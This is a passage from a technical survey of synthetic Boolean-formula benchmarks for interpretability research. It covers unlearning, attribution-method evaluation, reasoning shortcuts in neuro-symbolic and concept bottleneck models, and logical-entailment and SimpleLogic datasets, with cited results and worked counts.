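Kong and colleagues also measured how much of the network's weight space belongs to each clause alone. If $W_i$ is the weight vector of clause $i$, its capacity is

$$\frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A clause whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two clauses with identical vectors have at most 1/2 each. The maximum total for eight clauses is 8. Over five runs, the average total was 3.9 in the unsplit networks, 7.0 after clause-aware splits and 6.8 after random splits. By this measure, both kinds of split reduced interference by about the same amount.

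Splitting helped most when the original network had few neurons. With eight neurons, the benefit grew with the number of clauses in the formula and levelled off at around 16. When a trainable layer mixed the variables before they reached the neurons, structured and random splits both averaged 85.7 percent over ten runs, compared with 80.2 percent without splitting.

### A clause that the network no longer detects

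In the splitting experiments, clearer codes and higher accuracy went together. The unlearning experiments by Kodama and colleagues separate the two. They trained networks on DNF formulas and then tried to erase one clause without harming the others, using three methods:

- Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on the examples to be forgotten.
- The task-vector method trains a copy further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network.
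- Distillation trains a new network from random starting weights to imitate the old one, using only data that exclude the target clause.

Once a network no longer detected the clause, they used cosine distance to compare the clause's weights before and after erasure. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular vectors. They also retrained the networks on examples of only the other clauses and counted how often the true positive rate on the erased clause returned to 80 percent within 60 epochs.

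| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Clause recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0% of runs |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the clause's weight pattern was almost unchanged, although the network no longer detected the clause. The hand-built network for $f$ shows how this is possible. Lowering the first clause neuron's bias from −3 to −4 makes it output zero on every input without changing its four incoming weights.

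Inspecting the weights of such a network would reveal the clause's code, even though a behavioural test would show that the clause no longer affects the output. This difference matters because the recovery results show that the remaining code allowed the clause to return without a single example of it. An experimenter who wants to know whether training removed a concept or only stopped it from affecting the output needs both kinds of test.

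### Testing attribution methods with Boolean formulas

Attribution methods score how important each input variable is to a particular output. Nobody knows the correct scores for photographs, but with Boolean data, researchers can check the scores against the formula.

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues tested eight such methods in this way in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (2020). *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, from the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair, describes their data. Each dataset has 12 Boolean variables and contains each of the 4,096 possible assignments once. The first few variables determine the label (the first two in the XOR dataset), and the rest are irrelevant. An extra column lists the variables that are relevant in each row. For example, if an AND has one true and one false input, only the false one counts as relevant, because changing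 it would change the result.

According to the chair's summary, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), many of the methods failed even on XOR. They did better on simpler functions such as AND and OR, but their performance fell quickly as the formulas grew. The study first trained each network to 100 percent accuracy, because an explanation that seems wrong could otherwise be a correct description of a badly trained network.

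Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) repeated the experiment and added their own method, B-ReX, in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*. The table below shows the share of rows where a method's highest-scoring variables were exactly the relevant ones. The last column gives results for an AND of two XORs.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | XOR ∧ XOR |
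|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLift | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Saliency | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Input × gradient | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Some of these failures follow from a method's definition. Input × gradient multiplies each variable's value by the slope of the output with respect to it. If false is coded as 0, a false variable always scores zero, even when it is the reason for the output. With two variables, the method must therefore fail on three of the four rows for AND but only one of the four for OR. This probably explains most of the gap between 14 and 64 percent.

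#### The choice of baseline

A variable's Shapley value is the average change in output when that variable is added, taken over every order of adding the variables. The result depends on the value given to missing variables. Suppose missing variables are set to 0 and the target is $x_1 \oplus x_2$. On the input 11, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. These changes cancel, so both relevant variables score zero, the same as an irrelevant one. If missing variables take random values instead, each relevant variable scores −1/4 on this input and the irrelevant ones score zero, which matches the key.

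*XAI-Units* (2025), a software package for testing attribution methods, does not provide correct scores for general Boolean formulas because choosing a baseline is difficult. For single ANDs and ORs, it bases the correct scores on how many variables would have to change for the output to change.

#### Different answer keys

The key is open to dispute. When both inputs of an OR are true, changing either one alone doesn't change the result. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both inputs still matter. They replace the yes-or-no key with a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the given variable becomes decisive. Each input of the OR then has a responsibility of 1/2.

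One near miss for $f$ has only $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ active. Switching on $x_4$ would make the label true, so $x_4$ has responsibility 1. Each of the 12 variables in the other clauses has responsibility 1/4, because three other variables would have to change first. The three active variables have responsibility 0, since switching them off cannot make the label true. A key that lists only decisive variables contains $x_4$ alone, so the same scores could match one key and not the other.

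On random formulas of ten variables that included NOT and XOR, B-ReX came closest to the responsibility key. Its average divergence was 0.07 (zero means a perfect match), compared with about 0.11 for DeepLift and 0.27 for Shapley values. The test used only ten formulas of each size, and the comparison favours B-ReX because it was designed to estimate responsibility, while the other methods measure other quantities. In the repeated experiment with the older key, DeepLift and saliency did better than B-ReX on the AND of two XORs.

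### When the formula is a fair answer key

The formula's relevant variables are the correct answers for an attribution method only if the network uses them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects at both the centre and the edge were the intended evidence. The network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects no importance would score lower if it were judged against the intended evidence.

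The same can happen with $f$. A network can reach perfect accuracy on the training data from the first section's shortcut example using $x_1$ alone, while the formula's key also assigns credit to $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$.

The 12-variable datasets avoid this problem because they contain the whole truth table. If a network is right on all 4,096 rows, flipping a variable changes its answer exactly when it changes the formula's. But gradient methods also depend on how the output behaves for inputs between 0 and 1, which have no labels. The network computes $f$ perfectly whether the biases of the hand-built clause neurons are all −2.9 or all −3.2. On the near miss with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ active, the gradients for $x_1$ to $x_4$ are equal when the biases are −2.9, and the gradients for all variables are zero when the biases are −3.2. In both cases, the gradients fail to identify $x_4$ as the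 only variable whose flip would change the answer.

#### Redundant inputs

Redundant inputs make the key ambiguous even when the network has no errors. Suppose the experimenter adds a variable $x_{21}$ that always equals $x_1$. A network can use $x_1$, $x_{21}$ or both and give the same answers on the dataset. If it accepts either one as the first literal of the clause, switching off only one of them changes nothing. Both would therefore appear irrelevant in a test that flips one input at a time, although the network needs at least one of them. Under the responsibility measure, each would score 1/2 on an input where only that clause is true.

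Redundancy can also come from the sampling rule. If every example has exactly eight active variables out of 20, the value of $x_1$ follows from the other 19, so a network can classify every example correctly without using $x_1$. The recommended generator removes this exact dependence by varying the number of active variables independently of the label.

Computing the key from the trained network is safer than computing it from the formula. With 12 inputs, flipping each input one at a time on every row takes at most 49,152 comparisons, and the experimenter can search the network's truth table to compute responsibility. This key remains correct even if the network learned the wrong function, but it describes only the network's outputs on Boolean inputs.

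Zhang and colleagues instead set the weights by hand, so they know in advance which inputs the network uses. If a method gives wrong scores on such a network, it cannot be reliable for all networks of that kind. A method that gives correct scores on it may still fail on trained networks, whose weights can be much less orderly.

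## When the Boolean concepts are hidden in raw inputs

In the experiments so far, the network receives the value of every variable directly. In a harder setting, the variables are hidden in raw data, such as a row of images that each show a handwritten 0 or 1. The network has to extract these bits, called concepts in this literature, and a rule then turns them into a label. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the input and computes the label from them, usually with a simple learned layer. A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with logical rules. In the kind discussed here, the network predicts the concepts and a rule supplied by the experimenter gives the label.

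Concept labels are expensive, so researchers usually train neuro-symbolic models on the final labels alone. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, a set of wrong concepts that still produces the correct label for every training example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians still stops every time it should. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Unlike a planted spurious feature, a reasoning shortcut can give the right label for every row of the truth table, so no test of the final labels will detect it.

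### Negating both inputs of XOR

Suppose each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits. A separate network, here called a reader, turns each image into a bit. If both readers output the opposite of the digit shown, the label is still correct, because

$$(1-c_1)\oplus(1-c_2) = c_1 \oplus c_2$$

Gradient descent on XOR labels does not favor the correct readers over reversed ones, which swap 0 and 1. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, computes the probability of a label by summing the probabilities of all concept assignments that produce it. If the readers output 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the label 1 has probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $q$ with $1-q$ leaves this unchanged, so the correct and reversed readers have the same training loss. If the experimenter later replaces XOR with AND, the reversed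 readers give the wrong answer for 00 and 11.

#### Counting the alternatives

Assume that a reader treats all images of the same digit alike. It can then be correct, reversed, always 0 or always 1, which makes 16 possible pairs of readers. Each labelled example rules out the pairs that give it the wrong label:

| Examples in the training set | Pairs that fit XOR | Pairs that fit AND |
|---|---|---|
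| None | 16 | 16 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 11, 01 | 4 | 2 |
| 11, 01, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 1 |

For AND, three examples are enough to identify the correct readers. For XOR, the reversed readers still fit the labels however many labelled examples the experimenter adds. One concept label, such as the information that a particular image shows a 0, rules them out. A second rule can also rule them out. For example, if the experimenter also labels the pair 00 with its OR, which is 0, the reversed readers get that label wrong. The OR of the pair 01 would not help, because reversing both bits gives 10, which has the same OR.

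More examples can help when the rule is less symmetric. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads single digits and is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the correct sums, so 60 combinations fit the training set. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 fixes the readings of 2 and 3, and adding 4 + 2 = 6 fixes those of 4 and 5.

#### Separate readers and joint readers

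The count also depends on how the network reads the images. If a single network sees both images at once, it can assign any pair of bits to any pair of digits. With all possible inputs in the training set, the number of mappings that fit is

$$\prod_y N_y^{N_y}$$

where $N_y$ is the number of assignments with label $y$. This gives $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ mappings for XOR and $3^3 \cdot 1^1 = 27$ for AND, including the correct one in each case. AND is therefore the less ambiguous rule with separate readers and the more ambiguous one with a joint reader. One concept label no longer settles XOR either, because it fixes the reading of only one of the four pairs and leaves eight mappings.

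The same reasoning applies to the running example $f$. Suppose 16 images replace its variables, each image has its own reader, and the training set covers the whole truth table. A reversed reader would make an active variable count against a positive label, and a constant reader would make its variable irrelevant. Both would cause errors, so only the correct readers fit the training set. But if the network can also choose which image supplies which variable, it can reorder the variables within each clause and the clauses themselves, which gives $(4!)^4 \cdot 4! = 7{,}962{,}624$ mappings that fit.

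Marconato and colleagues present a general theorem that explains these cases. If a rule gives the same label to different assignments, and the network can represent any mapping from inputs to concepts, even infinitely many labelled examples do not determine the concepts. Every Boolean formula with at least two variables meets the first condition, because it has at least four assignments and only two labels. Restricting the network, as separate readers do, can reduce this ambiguity. Concept labels can too, and a few may be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* explains that one labelled image per digit can resolve the ambiguity left by the final labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that adding such examples, called prototypes, greatly reduced shortcuts in several neuro-symbolic models.

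### The rsbench suite

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks with known concepts and rules. Three use arithmetic on handwritten digits, three use logical patterns, and two use driving scenes. MNLogic is the closest to the datasets in the earlier sections. Its generator draws a random CNF formula, shows each variable as an image of a 0 or 1, and labels the row of images with the formula's value. The experimenter can set the number of variables and the number and length of clauses, or supply a formula.

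Each task comes with its true concepts, so researchers can score the concepts separately from the labels. One score is F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect model. Another is concept collapse, $1 - p/m$, where $p$ is the number of different assignments the model predicts and $m$ is the number it could predict. A joint reader for XOR that outputs 00 for every pair with label 0 and 01 for every pair with label 1 has perfect label accuracy but a collapse of 0.5. The two reversed readers have a collapse of 0 because they still produce all four assignments, even though their concept accuracy is zero.

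DeepProbLog, given the correct rule but no concept labels, had these average scores:

| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

In the driving task, label F1 fell to 0.62 when the rule changed to the ambulance version. Bortolotti and colleagues also scored ordinary networks, which have no explicit concepts, by fitting a linear classifier for each concept to the networks' internal activity. They warn that this method can misjudge what a network has learned, so the scores of models with explicit concepts are more reliable.

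An experiment on the XOR of four images closely matches the counting argument. DeepProbLog, using a separate reader for each image, reached 99 percent label accuracy and 51 percent concept accuracy. The label stays correct if an even number of readers are reversed, which allows eight combinations. Concept accuracy is 100 percent when no readers are reversed, 50 percent in the six combinations that reverse two, and 0 percent when all four are reversed. If training is equally likely to reach any of the eight, the expected concept accuracy is 50 percent.

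#### Counting shortcuts without training a network

The suite's counting tool, countrss, encodes the possible mappings from true to learned concepts as one logical formula. The formula is true only for mappings that produce the correct label for every training example, and a standard solver counts the formula's solutions. The tool assumes that the input always reveals the true concepts and that the concepts determine a single label.

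For three bits, Bortolotti and colleagues report these counts, which include the correct mapping:

| Training set | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 192 | 48 if positive, 336 if negative |
| All eight examples | 24 | 6 |

A short calculation reproduces them. Each learned bit depends on a different true bit, which allows six orderings, and each of the three readers can be any of the four kinds, so there are $6 \cdot 4^3 = 384$ mappings. One XOR example rules out half of them. A positive AND example rules out many more mappings than a negative one, because all three learned bits must then be 1. With all eight examples, AND leaves only the six orderings, while XOR leaves $6 \cdot 4 = 24$ mappings because it also allows an even number of reversed readers.

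### When the network also learns the rule

Concept bottleneck models usually learn the final layer as well as the concepts, so both the concepts and the rule can be wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines a joint reasoning shortcut as a wrong combination of concepts and rule that fits the training data. Learned concepts have no names until someone inspects them, so the definition allows a model to reorder its concepts or relabel their values, as long as its rule undoes the change.

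By this definition, the reversed readers for XOR no longer count as a shortcut. With two separate readers and all four examples, a model can reverse either bit and adjust its rule to match, and every solution that fits the examples is correct up to this relabelling. A person still has to find out which value each reader assigns to which digit.

Other tasks become far more ambiguous. If the label is the parity of the sum of two digits, a model can replace each digit with its parity and still predict every label correctly. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule.

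They demonstrated the effect on new inputs by leaving out one kind of pair during training. The training set contained pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit these by reducing each digit to its parity and subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a valid label. The table shows how a concept bottleneck model performed with different kinds of extra training data:

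| Extra training data | Label F1, pairs seen in training | Label F1, even then odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Examples of the rule do not help by themselves, because they refer to the actual digits, which the model's own concepts do not match. A model with correct concepts may still learn a rule that fails on unseen pairs. Several methods that need no extra labels failed to improve the concepts or the rule. One of them, contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, did reduce collapse.

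#### A condition that guarantees correct concepts

The paper also counts the deterministic joint shortcuts, in which every true assignment maps to exactly one learned assignment and every learned assignment to exactly one label. It proves that if there are none, every model that fits the label distribution perfectly has the correct concepts and rule, up to reordering and relabelling.

The theorem makes the same two assumptions as countrss and adds one about the final layer. If two assignments lead to different labels, a model that divides probability between them must be less confident in its answer than it would be given whichever single assignment produces the more confident answer. Without this assumption, a model could fit the data with uncertain concepts even if no deterministic shortcut existed.

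The experiments agree with the theorem in a simple case. The full digit-addition task has no joint shortcuts when one network reads each digit separately. A concept bottleneck model trained only on the sums reached a concept F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.09 for the same kind of model on the parity of the sum.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the training labels as constraints on how to name what the network recognises. Suppose a network sorts images into four groups, $n_0$ to $n_3$, and each group needs a different digit from 0 to 3. The intended names are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the training data say only that

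$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3$$

Eight namings satisfy both equations. Labelling $n_0$ as 0 forces $n_3$ to be 3 and leaves two namings. Also labelling $n_1$ as 1 leaves only the intended one.

Takemura and colleagues show that a problem can have shortcuts even when no two names can be swapped. In their example, the names of three groups must satisfy $n_1 = n_0 + 1$ and $n_2 = n_1 + 1$, counting modulo 3. Swapping any two names breaks an equation, but the assignments 012, 120 and 201 all satisfy both. A full search is therefore necessary, and they prove that deciding whether a problem has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true.

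Their search still took less than a second on each of the eight rsbench tasks they tested, in simplified form. These are the numbers of shortcuts, excluding the intended mapping:

| Task | Any mapping | One-to-one mappings only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 0 |
| Coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
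| 3D objects | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Driving scenes (real and synthetic) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The simplifications affect how to read the larger counts. For the last three rows, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples per task, and they reduced the coloured-shape task from 18 concepts to 8. Adding examples could remove shortcuts but not create them, so a full training set might leave far fewer. The search also stopped at 10,000 mappings.

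The one-to-one column has the opposite problem, because it excludes shortcuts that networks do learn. In the rsbench experiments, DeepProbLog solved the even-or-odd task using only about half of the ten digit labels, so it must have given several digits the same label. A zero in that column is reassuring only if the training method prevents networks from merging digits in this way.

Takemura and colleagues also tested how many concept labels are needed to remove all the shortcuts without the one-to-one restriction. They added labels one at a time, each to exclude a remaining shortcut. XOR needed one label, the even-or-odd task needed two, and the real driving scenes needed 21, one for every concept in the task.

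### Synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models

The concepts can also be incomplete or badly labelled, which is hard to measure in real datasets. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built two generators that control these faults. One draws cartoon robots of two types. Each robot has nine binary body parts, some of which come in several visible subtypes, giving 7,680 possible robots. The experimenter chooses a function that gives the probability of each type from the body parts, then renders the robots as images, text or tables. The other generator draws filled-in Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Each of its 27 concepts is true when a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and the label is the AND of all 27.

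The experimenter can vary the labelling rule, how often each robot appears, how finely the concepts divide the body parts, and how many concept labels are wrong or missing. Image resolution controls how hard the concepts are to detect. Most of the models receive concept labels during training, so the experiments mainly test failures other than reasoning shortcuts.

#### Missing concepts and hidden information

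In the robot experiment, a person may correct the model's concepts before the final layer computes the label. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88 percent of the time. The standard concept bottleneck model had these accuracies:

| Concepts used in training | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the labelling rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts found in a limited sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
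| The same concepts, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The second model lacks a concept it needs, pointed feet. Its training sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and its concept list had a separate entry for each of the six. About 40 percent of the test robots had an unseen foot shape, so all the foot concepts were false for them, even after correction. The model was right on 77 percent of these robots and 92 percent of the others. More elaborate architectures, which let extra image information bypass the concepts, did not beat the ordinary network either.

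In the third row, correcting the concepts lowers the model's accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage, meaning that the final layer uses information in the exact concept probabilities beyond whether each concept is present. When they replaced the probabilities with the model's own yes-or-no predictions, without correcting any, accuracy fell by a similar amount.

The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers recovered 42 percent of the possible gain, while the language model's recovered only 11 percent. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

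#### An AND of 27 concepts

For Sudoku, a model could abstain on a board, but it had to be right on 99 percent of the boards it classified. With clear images, the concept bottleneck model classified 80 percent of the boards without help, and the ordinary network classified 3 percent. At low resolution, the concept bottleneck model's share fell to 59 percent, although each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If the errors were independent, detectors that were each 99 percent accurate would make at least one mistake on 24 percent of boards, and detectors that were each 97 percent accurate would do so on 56 percent.

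The Sudoku rule has a weakness as a test of whether a model learned the whole AND, because no completed board can break exactly one of the 27 conditions. For example, if all the columns and eight of the rows are valid, each digit appears nine times on the board and eight times in those rows, so the last row is valid too. A final layer that ignores one of the conditions can therefore still label every board correctly.

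Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them. They expect a result to transfer to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, such as checking a document that is valid only if many separate conditions hold. They warn that the benchmark tasks are simpler than real ones, so the accuracies and savings in human work may be too optimistic, and that they tested only some of the mechanisms that affect these models.

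## Logic problems given as formulas or text

In most of the experiments so far, one formula labels all the inputs, and each input is an assignment or a picture of one. An input can also be a formula or a list of sentences, with a label that answers a logical question about it. The target concept is then logical inference, and a network that has learned it should give correct answers for formulas that were not in its training data. A solver program can still compute every answer, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Written problems also contain cues that assignments lack, such as the length of a formula, the number of rules in a list, or whether a particular word occurs.

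### Entailment between two formulas

A formula $A$ entails a formula $B$ if every assignment that makes $A$ true also makes $B$ true. For example, $p \wedge q$ entails $q$, but $q \vee r$ does not entail $r$. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of formula pairs labelled by whether the first entails the second.

The simplest generator alternates between random pairs that pass this test and random pairs that fail it. Evans and colleagues measured what such a generator gives away:

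| Property | $A$ entails $B$ | $A$ does not entail $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Main connective of $A$ is AND | 35% | 20% |
| Main connective of $B$ is AND | 13% | 33% |
| Main connective of $B$ is OR | 34% | 16% |
| Assignments that satisfy $A$ (average) | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Variables in $B$ but not in $A$ (average) | 0.80 | 1.39 |

If $A$ is an AND, it is true on few assignments, which leaves few chances for $B$ to fail. If $B$ is an OR, it is true on many assignments, so it is easy to entail. A model that ignores $A$ and answers "entails" when the main connective of $B$ is OR, "does not entail" when it is AND, and at random otherwise will be right about 60 percent of the time.

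The team therefore set balance requirements. Positive and negative pairs had to be equally common and match in the average length of each formula, the number of times each connective occurs at each level of nesting, and the number of variables that only $B$ contains. To meet them, the generator searches for sets of four formulas such that

$$A_1 \vDash B_1, \qquad A_2 \vDash B_2, \qquad A_1 \nvDash B_2, \qquad A_2 \nvDash B_1$$

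where $\vDash$ means "entails". One such set has $A_1 = p$, $B_1 = p \vee q$, $A_2 = \neg p \wedge \neg q$ and $B_2 = \neg q$. Each formula appears in one positive pair and one negative pair, so every property of $A$ alone or $B$ alone is equally common with both labels, including properties that nobody thought to measure. As in XOR data, only the two parts together determine the label.

To check for leaks, Evans and colleagues proposed one-sided baselines, models that receive only $A$ or only $B$. Such a model cannot detect entailment, so a score clearly above 50 percent would mean the generator is flawed. If the test set contains complete sets of four, the score must be exactly 50 percent, because a model that receives only $A$ gives the same answer for both pairs containing that $A$.

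One-sided models cannot detect cues that depend on both formulas, and one such cue remained. On average, $B$ had 1.25 new variables in positive pairs and 1.60 in negative pairs, which breaks the last requirement. A small network that received the symbols of both formulas but not their order scored 57.1 percent, which is a fairer baseline than 50. A transformer scored 56.8 percent, an LSTM 68.3 percent, and an LSTM that followed the nesting of each formula 77.8 percent. The team's own model, PossibleWorldNet, scored 98.6 percent. It evaluates both formulas on up to 256 random vectors, which serve as assignments, and multiplies the results. The definition of entailment is therefore already built into its design, and it only has to learn the meaning of the connectives.

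### SimpleLogic and a BERT built by hand

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could learn inference from examples. Its SimpleLogic problems consist of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, then sad") and a query. Each problem is labelled according to whether the query follows from the facts and rules. The adjectives act as Boolean variables, and their ordinary meanings are irrelevant. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and a reasoning depth of at most six. Each rule has one to three conditions.

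A procedure called forward chaining solves these problems. It starts with a list of the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, given the facts $p$ and $q$ and the rules $p \wedge q \to r$, $r \to s$ and $s \wedge t \to u$, the first pass adds $r$ and the second adds $s$, so $s$ has depth 2. The query $u$ is false because nothing proves $t$. The depth of a false query is how far a search must go before every possible proof fails.

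The team first showed that their language model, the 12-layer version of BERT, has enough capacity for the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer converts the text into rules with exactly three conditions, adding conditions that are always true where necessary. Each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer, looks up whether earlier steps have proved each condition. The resulting value $v$ is at least 0.8 if they have and at most 0.2 if they have not. Two neurons then compute

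$$10\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2+v_3-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2+v_3-2.4)\big]$$

If all three conditions hold, the values add up to at least 2.4 and the result is 1, but if one is missing, they add up to at most 2.2 and the result is 0. This is the clause neuron from the first section with a cap on its output. The hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10, so lack of capacity cannot explain a trained BERT's failures.

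### Two ways to sample the same problems

Uniform sampling would be a poor choice here, because over 99.99 percent of the problems would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- Rule-Priority (RP) draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and computes its label by forward chaining.
- Label-Priority (LP) first decides which adjectives will be true and arranges them all in layers. It then adds rules whose conditions come from the previous layer and have the same truth value as the conclusion. It also adds random rules, but none that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts.

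Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The team generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 at each reasoning depth, and trained BERT to predict the labels. The table shows BERT's test accuracy in percent at each depth. In the column headings, the arrow points from the training data to the test data, and "both" means a mixture of RP and LP. LP\* is a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

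| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

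The hand-built BERT would score 100 percent in every cell, because the sampling method does not affect whether a query follows from its facts and rules. The trained networks did well only on the kind of data they were trained on. Training on data from both methods did not fix this, since a small change to LP lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55 percent.

### Why the number of rules predicts the label

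Adding a rule or a fact can make a query provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to be labeled "true". In the RP data, 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules are labeled "true", compared with 92.7 percent of those with 80 rules.

The number of rules in a problem predicts the label for the same reason that Hamming weight predicts $f$ in earlier sections. For a fixed query, each possible rule or fact is a Boolean variable that is active when the problem includes it. Thirty adjectives allow 122,670 different rules and 30 facts. The query is provable if the problem includes everything needed for at least one proof, so the label is a DNF without negations, with one clause for each possible proof. The number of rules makes up most of the Hamming weight.

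The number of facts is a cue for the same reason. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a "branching factor", the average length of a problem's rules and facts, and found that positive labels became less common as this average rose.

### What it costs to remove a cue

The team then removed the rule-count cue from the RP data. For each number of rules, they kept equally many positive and negative problems, without changing how common that number was or the size of the dataset. If a share $p$ of the problems with a given number of rules have the more common label, this requires generating at least

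$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems as before, to find enough with the rarer label. For 80 rules, $k$ is about 7. The team generated ten times as many problems, 5.6 million in all, and balanced only those with up to 80 rules, which make up about 90 percent of the data. Extending the balance to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as many. These were the accuracies at depth 6:

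| Test data | Trained on RP | Trained on balanced RP |
|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Balanced RP | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| LP | 57.3% | 68.1% |

The network trained on ordinary RP data lost 7 points on the balanced test, which Zhang and colleagues attribute entirely to its use of the rule count. But the network trained on balanced data also lost almost 3 points on that test, so the balanced problems are probably harder in themselves. The 11-point gain on LP is clearer evidence and shows that the cue had been hurting generalisation, though a score of 68 percent is still far from a solution.

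Removing several cues together requires many more problems. Of the RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are positive, and balancing them requires 5.5 times as many problems. Of those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5 percent are positive, and balancing requires 20 times as many. Of those that also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1 percent are positive, and balancing requires 56 times as many. Each figure covers only one combination of values, and other combinations may be less balanced. The team adds that there are potentially countless cues, some too complex for a person to describe, and concludes that nobody can identify and remove them all.

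The argument that balancing takes too much computation applies to generating problems at random and discarding most of them. Evans and colleagues avoid this with their sets of four, which use each formula with both labels and so balance all its properties at once. *RobustLR* (2022), a test of deductive reasoning that includes negation, does something similar for lists of rules. Its generator makes the numbers of statements with each label similar within each list, so the list's length reveals little about the label. However, cues that connect the query to the rules can remain, such as how often the query's adjective occurs in them. The argument that there are countless cues is therefore stronger than the one about computation, because balancing the known cues cannot show that no others exist.

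### Replies with newer models

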